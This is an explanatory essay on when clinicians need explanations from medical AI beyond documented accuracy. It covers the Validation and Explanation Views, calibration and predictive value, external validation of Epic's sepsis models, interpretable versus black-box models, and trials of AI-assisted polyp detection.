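# When and why clinicians need explanations from AI beyond documented accuracy

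## Accuracy records, explanations and the dispute between them

Clinical AI systems use a patient's data to produce a finding on a scan, a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommended treatment. Many of the most accurate systems reach these outputs in ways their users cannot follow. Clinicians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a good record of accuracy in testing is enough reason to act on such a system's output, or whether the clinician also needs to know why the system produced it for this patient.

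In an ordinary case, a 68-year-old man comes into hospital breathless and feverish. A day later, the ward's software estimates his risk of dying during the stay at 30%. The software has a good accuracy record, meaning that its developers documented how it did on thousands of patients whose outcomes they already knew, but it gives no reason for the figure. The doctor had thought the man moderately ill and must now decide whether to call intensive care, order more tests, speak to the family or carry on as before. *Before the Clinic* (2025) quotes a junior clinician who described this position as having "just a number". The clinician said that such a number is still usable but carries less weight in the decision than a number one understands.

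### How the tools learn, and why some are black boxes

Diagnostic tools estimate what condition a patient has now, and prognostic tools estimate what will happen to the patient later. The man's 30% is a prognosis. Developers build both kinds of tool from past cases with known answers, or labels, such as whether a scan showed a tumour or whether a patient died. The model makes a prediction for each case, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the predictions closer to the labels. After many rounds, the developers test the model on cases they held back. This is called validation, and its documented results are the accuracy record. External validation uses patients from places that did not supply the training data.

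Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) built a real system of this kind, described in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They used 216,221 hospital stays at two American academic medical centres and kept 21,751 for testing. Their model used the whole electronic record, including free-text notes, to predict death in hospital. They measured its accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Twenty-four hours after admission, the model's AUROC was 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for an older warning score. At the first hospital, staff would have had to examine 7.4 flagged patients to find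 one who would die, compared with 14.3 using the older score.

That is a strong record, but the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so this was not external validation. AUROC also measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. It does not measure calibration, which is whether about 30 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 30% actually die. The team reported calibration in a supplement.

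The older score is an example of an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its actual calculation. It is a logistic regression with 28 factors, which has the form

log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₈x₂₈

where each x is a fact about the patient and each b is the weight the model gives it. Anyone with the list of weights can redo the sum and see which facts pushed the result up. The newer model is a deep neural network. For one patient it processed 175,639 data points through layers of nodes, each of which combines results from the layer before, so that a single weight has no clinical meaning of its own. Such a model is a black box. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that engineers could still describe its workings completely. The description would just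 be too unwieldy for a person to understand. Company secrecy can hide a system's workings too, as can a user's lack of technical training, but those are different obstacles, and simplifying the model would not remove the first of them.

### What an explanation looks like

Here, an explanation means information about why the system gave this output for this patient, as distinct from how often the system is right. The literature uses the word more loosely. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 85 papers that tried to define explainability. The review concluded that scholars do not agree on what an explanation is. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann and colleagues, 2020) gives a widely quoted definition close to the one used here, that explainability lets a person reconstruct why the system arrived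 at its prediction.

An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, whereas a black box needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or text supplies after the output. Suppose the system behind the 30% uses the man's chest X-ray as well as his chart. Its developers could then offer the doctor any of four common forms of post hoc explanation.

A heat map would colour the X-ray red over the base of the right lung, where the image influenced the output most, and blue where it had little influence. The colours show where the important area is, but not what made it important. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes this weakness, which critics call the interpretability gap. The red patch might reflect infection, fluid or the edge of a medical device. The doctor has to interpret it, and people tend to do so in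 line with what they already believe.

The same technique works on text. Rajkomar and colleagues showed the highlighted chart of a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Their model put her risk of death at 19.9%, while the older score put it at 9.3%. The highlights marked antibiotics, a nursing record of high pressure-ulcer risk, the word "pleurx" (the trade name of a small chest tube), and notes about malignant fluid and infection around the lung. A doctor would recognise all of these as signs of serious illness. The woman died ten days after admission, but one death is not enough to show that 19.9% was the right figure.

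A list of weighted factors would break the number into parts. It might start from 4% for a typical inpatient, add 12 points for the man's oxygen requirement, 8 for a raised blood lactate and 7 for rapid breathing, and subtract 1 for steady blood pressure. Researchers use this form most often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that presented the importance of individual factors and 14 that presented examples.

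Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, produced such lists of weighted factors for a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Their method scores each reading by how far it moves the prediction away from that for a baseline patient, built from the median values of 100 randomly drawn training cases. A different baseline could therefore give a different list for the same patient. The team also tried two less common forms of explanation. A counterfactual lists changes that would have brought the patient below the high-risk threshold, such as a slower heart rate and a lower oxygen requirement. A rule lists conditions that are together enough to keep the patient above it. The 39 participating nurses and physicians rated the weighted factors highest for trust and understanding, but these ratings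 are evidence of what clinicians like, not yet of whether their decisions improve.

An explanation based on similar past cases might show the doctor the twenty earlier patients whose charts most resemble the man's, six of whom died. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends this form for clinicians who want real cases as evidence for a decision. The doctor could open the six charts and find, say, that four of the patients had advanced cancer, which this man does not have. The system's retrieval method still determines which patients count as similar.

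A written rationale would explain in a sentence or two that his oxygen needs rose overnight, his lactate is high and the X-ray shows shadowing at the right base. Developers now use language models to draft such texts. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians in which formats designed for clinicians, including this kind of narrative, scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw plots of factor weights. The paper also warns that fluent language can persuade people to rely on a system too much. A rationale can read like a colleague's reasoning whether or not it matches anything the model computed.

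This possible mismatch affects every post hoc explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers explained each network with LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate a complex one near a single case. The brain regions that LIME marked as important only partly overlapped between networks. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated them poorly, and a clinician looking at the explanations cannot tell which.

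### Two views of when a clinician may act

Holm divides the debate into two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output in her decisions once the device has been validated to the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified in using the output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation "enabling her to understand why the output was produced".

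The Validation View is that validation is sufficient, and the Explanation View is that an explanation is necessary. The Explanation View does not imply that an explanation would be enough without validation. The two views therefore conflict only when a validated system gives an output without an explanation, as in the ward doctor's case. Both views could also be wrong. Validation might be insufficient in her case, but something other than an explanation, such as a repeat blood test or a colleague's opinion, might provide what is missing.

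*To explain or not to explain?* lists several things people expect explanations to help with: finding flaws in a system, judging whether an output deserves trust, checking that the system does not rely on noise in its training data, and telling patients why a course of action was recommended. Holm defends the Explanation View mainly by pointing to decisions that doctor and patient make together, where the patient is owed reasons. He concedes that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough for other decisions. He adds that no output, however accurate, can settle what to do, because the choice also depends on what the patient values.

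Holm also answers the complaint that post hoc explanations misdescribe the model. He argues that the ideal gas law simplifies real gases and still explains their behaviour, so a simplified account of a neural network could also be a real explanation. The analogy is fair but limited. Physicists know when the gas law fails, and Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

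Clinicians are divided. Most of those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that interprets heart tracings, did not mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. One said they wanted "to know less" in practice, because clinicians already have too much to take in. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, assumes instead that they must be able to understand and verify the logic of a prediction. The need for an explanation probably depends on the stakes of the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to stop treatment, which families often dispute because the medical reasons are unclear to them. A black-box model is poorly suited to such decisions, though the paper allows that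 a more accurate prognosis might outweigh the lack of an explanation.

An accurate tool that gives no reasons can also go unused. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who worked without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, but no study has tested this, and the software's many false alarms would also account for the result.

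### London's argument for accuracy

In 2019, the ethicist Alex John London published the best-known case for putting accuracy first. He begins with an expectation that goes back to Greek philosophy, that experts can explain why their recommendations work. A structural engineer meets this expectation because she can defend each choice in a bridge's design by explaining what loads the bridge must carry and how its materials behave.

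London argues that medicine is different because its knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. Clinicians also apply trial results to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial. They cannot always say what they relied on, so even an experienced doctor's judgement can be a black box.

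The next part of the argument is that even where medicine had a theory, test results were often more reliable. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, however plausible the biology behind them.

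If careful testing is a more reliable basis for trusting a system than understanding how it works, a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can follow it gives up a well-supported benefit for a doubtful one, and harms its patients. Less sensitive tests miss more people who are ill, and less specific ones send more healthy people for procedures they do not need. London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, calls the result "avoidable morbidity and mortality", which is why he regards a blanket preference for simpler models as dangerous. He adds that seeing inside a model can mislead. A model may link a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, but knowing this does not tell a doctor how to prevent readmission.

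London would accept a black box only for the specific tasks on which testing has established its accuracy. He wants prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, to compare the system with standard care on clinically important outcomes. He also wants hospitals to keep auditing the system after they install it, because patients and practice change.

His history is persuasive, and it shows that good medicine does not always require a known mechanism. The comparison with drugs has limits, chiefly that a model's accuracy can drop when it moves to another hospital. The claim about lost lives also depends on black boxes being more accurate than interpretable models, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, among others, denies that they have to be. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best of them can at most equal the best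 overall. That is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and the argument concerns the best possible algorithms, not the ones a hospital can buy. The results of Rajkomar and colleagues do not settle the matter either. Their network beat a 28-factor score by a wide margin, but it also used far more data.

### Where the literature stands

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed the published arguments on whether explanations are necessary. On 1 May 2024 they searched six databases covering medicine, technology and philosophy, with no date limit. They included peer-reviewed work in English that argued for its position from stated premises, and excluded papers that merely mentioned an advantage of explainability. This left 34 publications from 25 journals over six years. They coded each one line by line, grouped the arguments into nine themes, including consent, trust and liability, and counted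 the papers on each side. They found no consensus and no trend over time.

They did find two figureheads, London and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2018, Floridi and colleagues proposed adding "explicability" to autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice as a fifth principle of AI ethics.

A second review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), used a partly different set of databases and found 17 papers in favour of a general requirement and 27 against. The count of 27 overstates the opposition to explanations, because it includes papers that call for them in certain contexts but reject a rule for every case.

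Blackman and Veerapen also conclude that the arguments so far do not make explanations necessary. They exclude black boxes that decide without a clinician, and they think many advocates of explanation have confused those with systems that only advise one. They compare advisory systems to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them every day by weighing them against everything else they know about the patient. In their view, doctors can treat a black-box output the same way, as one more opinion.

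This verdict is an argument rather than a result of the count, and it depends on the clinician having something to weigh the output against. Blackman and Veerapen say of recommended treatments that a clinician with other knowledge to draw on can manage without an explanation, and that a clinician with none could not judge an explanation anyway. The doctor on the ward fits neither description. She can examine the man, repeat his lactate and look at the X-ray, but she cannot work out his chance of dying from the thousands of entries in his chart. Whether the accuracy record is enough for her depends on what she can find out about this particular output, which is a more practical question than the one that separates Holm's two views.

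## What an accuracy record says about the next patient

An accuracy record consists of counts from past patients. To apply it to a new patient, a doctor has to assume that he resembles those patients and that the software works on his data as it did on theirs. Even if both assumptions hold, the usual measures of accuracy do not give the probability that a particular output is right.

### From test results to one patient

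Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly flags. Its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. Testers measure both on patients whose true condition they already know, but a doctor with a positive result is still trying to find out whether her patient is ill. The positive predictive value is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. It depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and also on how common the disease is among the patients tested.

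The table shows what happens when a hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients.

| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

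The tool is equally good in both columns. Where the disease is rare, there are so many healthy patients that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease. Negative results are more reliable when the disease is rare. In the 1% column, 891 of 892 negative results are right, compared with 720 of 740 in the 20% column.

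The doctor can also start from her own estimate for this patient instead of the hospital's average. A positive result from this tool multiplies the odds of disease by nine, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. If she first put the odds at 1 to 4, they become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. This works only if the result gives her new evidence. If the tool flagged the man because of the same fever and low oxygen that she had already included in her estimate, she would be counting them twice. The accuracy record does not show which facts the tool relied on for him. A faithful list of them would show her the overlap, so an explanation can be useful even when the record is excellent.

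### Calibration

The tool gave the man a probability of 30% rather than a yes or no. Sensitivity and specificity apply to such a tool only after someone chooses a cut-off above which it raises an alert. The relevant property for the probability itself is calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed deaths.

Good discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly by risk, does not guarantee good calibration. If all of a well-calibrated model's outputs were halved, a 30% risk would become 15% and a 10% risk would become 5%. The patients' ranking would stay the same, so the AUROC would not change, but the model would understate every risk by half. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is well calibrated overall but cannot distinguish a dying patient from a healthy one.

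*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap in software that hospitals already use. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment improves survival. The researchers ran a sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. Its AUROC was 0.89, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Predicted and observed risk differed by about five percentage points on average, in a population where only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. A clinician who read the score as a percentage could have been badly misled, even though the model ranked patients well.

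The same study shows how much an overall figure depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and many of these patients were presumably easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. That number is more relevant to a doctor whose patient has just been admitted this way. It is still an average over a varied group, and a narrower group would have fewer past cases for estimating accuracy.

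### Reliability without seeing inside

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out when a doctor may believe a black box's output. They first argue that explanation methods cannot justify that belief. If a second algorithm produces a heat map to show how the first one works, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the second describes the first correctly, and she usually cannot follow the second one either. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to a simple interpretable model, where the doctor can check the calculation directly.

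Their alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma use the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is right because the system is reliable, although none of them can retrace the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

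- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with data from the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including the methods that engineers used to design, code and run the system.
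- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge and approve what the system does.

In medicine, Durán and Jongsma give the most weight to expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They also suggest adding transparency as an indicator of reliability, and at one point call it necessary though not sufficient. That fits poorly with their main claim that reliability can justify belief without transparency, and they leave the relation between transparency and reliability for later work.

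They also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and believe they are putting safety first. The accuracy record supports the belief about risk, but doctors and families still have to weigh the harms of treating too early against those of treating too late.

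Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the four indicators identify the right concerns but are too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma do not say how much validation is enough or how accurate a medical system has to be. Their formal definition compares a reliable system with an unreliable one whose earlier results were right by luck. Grote objects that this sets a low standard, since a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable. He adds that good overall performance may not show that a model is reliable in an individual case, just as a drug's average effect does not show what is best for one patient.

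### The Epic sepsis model

Computational reliabilism treats past performance as evidence about the next case. That evidence weakens under distribution shift, when a system is used with different patients or equipment from those it was tested on. Grote explains that a shift can occur because a hospital labels its data differently, treats a different mix of patients or uses different cameras. Any statistical model can lose accuracy this way, but he considers deep learning models especially vulnerable because they use so many input variables.

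The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, shows how far a developer's accuracy record can differ from results elsewhere. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

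*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation and other data from the company, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

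The results at the alert threshold were worse than you would expect from the AUROC alone. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes columns on medical safety, reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its positive results were correct, which is about what the formula above gives for a condition present in 7% of stays.

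Distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap, because the two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes it used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Dutta and colleagues later scored the same outputs for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Results for Epic's first model also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

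This first model was a logistic regression, the same kind of calculation as the older 28-factor score for predicting death. It was opaque because the company kept its details secret, not because it was complex. One suspected weakness was that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics after they suspect an infection, so a score that rises with the order partly reflects what the doctor already suspects. Anyone with a full list of the inputs could have raised this concern without testing the model on patients, but testing was still needed to find out how poorly it worked.

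Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes its calculation much harder to follow, and each hospital can adjust it using data on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using scores it produced during live use. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The less interpretable model was more accurate, but Epic had changed the design in several ways at once, so the comparison does not show that the added complexity caused the improvement.

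To compare the sites, the team set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged encounters that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
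| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but fall well below the threshold at the other three sites. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but alerts were right less often there than in Oregon because MetroHealth had a much lower rate of sepsis. Even at the site where alerts were right most often, about three in four flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. The second version is still clearly better than the first, which illustrates Grote's worry that improving on a predecessor is a weak test.

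The 2026 record also has gaps. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a full blood count, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available, which removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. The definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so it excluded anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order those cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version came in.

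An alert is also less useful if the doctor already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores produced before anyone had ordered a lactate test, the AUROC for their main definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This kind of test partly addresses the double-counting problem because it measures what the tool adds before the clinician acts. The lower figure is closer to the situation of the doctor on the ward, who already has a lactate result.

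By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis tool, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not publish the first large multicentre validation of the second version until February 2026, more than three years after its release. They say that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally. A doctor in such a hospital may have only the developer's record, from other patients, and no evidence of how the tool performs where she works.

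### Drugs, models and local testing

Grote objects to London's comparison of AI systems with drugs, arguing that trial results transfer better for drugs than for models. If a drug trial includes all the relevant patient groups, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere, but a model's performance can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city.

The contrast makes sense because a drug acts on the body, whereas a model works on data about the body. Those data depend on the scanner, how quickly the laboratory returns results and what nurses enter in the chart, so two hospitals may treat very similar patients and still give a model very different inputs. The contrast is one of degree, though, and Grote notes that philosophers of science also dispute how far drug trial results carry over to other settings.

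His example is a field study by Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), who followed a deep learning system in clinics in Thailand. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, and had surpassed expert eye doctors during its development. In one hospital, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable, so the system's earlier accuracy was of no use to those patients.

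An explanation would not have solved this problem, because an ungradable photograph produced no diagnosis to explain. The clinic needed better light. Staff could at least see the failure and retake the picture or refer the patient. A more dangerous shift would cause the system to produce confident results that are wrong more often than its record suggests. Clinicians might not notice for some time, because each result would look normal.

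Blackman and Veerapen reply to Grote that poor transfer reflects the quality of an algorithm and its training data. If developers are open about how they built and tested a system, a hospital can identify the problem without an explanation of each output. A clinician can check whether the training data included people of her patient's age and ethnicity, much as she would with a drug trial. They also point out that an explanation does not guarantee transfer, since the explanation for a wrong answer can look sensible.

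Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places, but he claims that opacity makes failures there harder to find. The sepsis studies support Blackman and Veerapen on this point. Researchers discovered the first version's poor performance and the second version's differing thresholds by comparing outputs with what happened to patients, without needing to explain any individual score.

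The reply still requires more of hospitals than it may appear to. Only a test on site, with the hospital's own equipment and routines, would have revealed the bad lighting in Thailand or the missing blood counts in Michigan. Comparing demographics would have missed both. Such tests also need many cases. Dutta and colleagues trained their local version on about 250,000 encounters, far more than a small hospital could supply. The two smallest hospitals in their system together recorded only 102 sepsis cases under the main definition, and as few as 19 under another. A local result can also go out of date. The team found no decline during a study of less than six months, but a new laboratory machine or a change in admissions could alter the result later.

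Local testing and disclosure therefore answer much of Grote's objection in hospitals that carry them out. A clinician who does not know whether her hospital has done so cannot assume that a published AUROC applies to her patient. An explanation of a single output would be a weak substitute, because she still would not know how often the system is right in her hospital.

### When the less accurate model may do more good

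Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that patients benefit from a system's output only through what clinicians do with it. Even if a system's high accuracy carried over perfectly to new patients, the system would do no good if clinicians ignored or misread its output. A less accurate system that they understand may therefore lead to better health.

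Algorithm aversion is the tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. Studies have found it most often among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and users who find the algorithm opaque. Experienced doctors using a black box that sometimes errs fit all three conditions.

An invented example shows how the argument could work. Suppose 100 patients have a disease. A black box correctly flags 90 of them, but doctors act on only 60% of its alerts, so 54 patients get treatment. An interpretable model correctly flags only 80, but doctors act on 80% of its alerts, so 64 get treatment. The result depends on how much more willing doctors are to act on the second model's alerts. The example also leaves out false alarms. If doctors act more readily on every alert from a model they understand, they will also act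 on more of the wrong ones. The interpretable model is better overall only if the benefit to the extra patients it helps outweighs the harm to the extra patients treated needlessly.

Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians do not always want the most accurate tool. In an interview study they cite, some pathologists only wanted a system to point out suspicious areas of a slide for them to examine. One said that such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate". For that job, knowing why the system marked an area may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. This applies only where clinicians can check the output themselves, as pathologists can by looking at the slide. The ward doctor has no comparable way to check a predicted 30% risk of death.

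Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. They cite Rudin's view that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes, particularly on structured data with naturally meaningful variables, such as blood pressure or laboratory results. But they want their main argument to hold even where interpretable models are less accurate.

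The argument only partly succeeds as a reply to London. It shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate systems had improved patients' health. But London also wanted trials that measure clinically important outcomes. A trial that randomly assigned wards to a black box or an interpretable model, then counted deaths and complications, would include the effects of any aversion among the doctors. If patients on the black-box wards did better, the doctors' preference for a model they understood would be a poor reason to replace the black box.

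Hatherley and colleagues do not report a trial of this kind, and the research on aversion they cite comes largely from general studies of decision-making. They claim only that the less accurate model may be better in some cases, which is reasonable given that evidence. The sepsis studies cannot answer the question for Epic's model either, because Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, and Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

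## Outputs a clinician can check

A system's average accuracy matters less to a doctor who can find out whether a particular output is right. An output is checkable if she can find this out in time to act on what she learns. Depending on the output, she can look for herself, consult the patient's record or order another test.

The quickest way for a clinician to check an output is usually to look. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, software can draw a box round a suspicious patch of the lining. The doctor looks at the patch and decides whether a growth is there.

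Clinicians can check written outputs against the patient's record. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's notes and writes that she reacted badly to penicillin in 2019. If that sentence links to the original note, the doctor can open it and check. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, recommend linking generated statements to their sources and timestamps wherever feasible, and displaying retrieved text separately from text the model composed. For generated text, they think this is often more useful than a list of weighted factors, because a fluent summary can look clinically sound even when the facts behind it are incomplete.

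They argue for these links but do not test them. Doctors at their hospital in Taiwan have used a language-model assistant on dialysis rounds since April 2024, but it has had no prospective clinical validation. Links also let a doctor check only what a summary contains, so they won't help a doctor notice that the model left out the penicillin reaction.

A further test is slower but can provide independent evidence. If software labels a mole malignant, a dermatologist can take a biopsy for a pathologist to examine. Some systems report things that no doctor could see in the same image, and a different test may be the only way to check them.

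### Polyp detection

Polyps are small growths on the bowel lining. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. During a colonoscopy, the doctor, called an endoscopist, inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, estimates that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice. Small, flat growths are especially easy to miss.

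*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that analyses live colonoscopy video. When the software detected a suspected polyp, it drew a blue box round it on a second monitor and played a sound to alert the endoscopist. She looked at the spot and decided whether it was a polyp. If it was, she removed it and a pathologist examined it. Neither her inspection nor the pathologist's examination required her to know why the software had drawn the box.

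Recognising a polyp is easier than finding one. *The AI in the room*, an article from ASGBI, a British and Irish surgeons' association, describes its writer's flash of irritation when software flagged a flat lesion the writer had just passed over. The irritation faded because the lesion was real.

Hsu and colleagues ran their trial at four Taiwanese hospitals whose endoscopists already found many adenomas. They randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without the software and analysed the results for 1,356 people.

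| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Adenomas per patient | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Advanced adenomas per patient | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| All polyps per patient | 1.97 | 1.71 |
| Minutes spent withdrawing the camera | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The top row is the adenoma detection rate, the usual measure of an endoscopist's quality. It was 5.2 percentage points higher with the software (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5). This showed that the software was not meaningfully worse than ordinary colonoscopy, but narrowly failed to show that it was better. Most of the extra adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller, and the number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed. But under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group qualified for a repeat colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2%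 in the other group.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best-supported gains raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 15% to 26%. But *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience, found rates of 34.5% with software and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

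The endoscopist's experience may explain some of this variation. In the Taiwanese trial, endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 58.0% of patients with the software and 47.9% without it. More experienced endoscopists gained less, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

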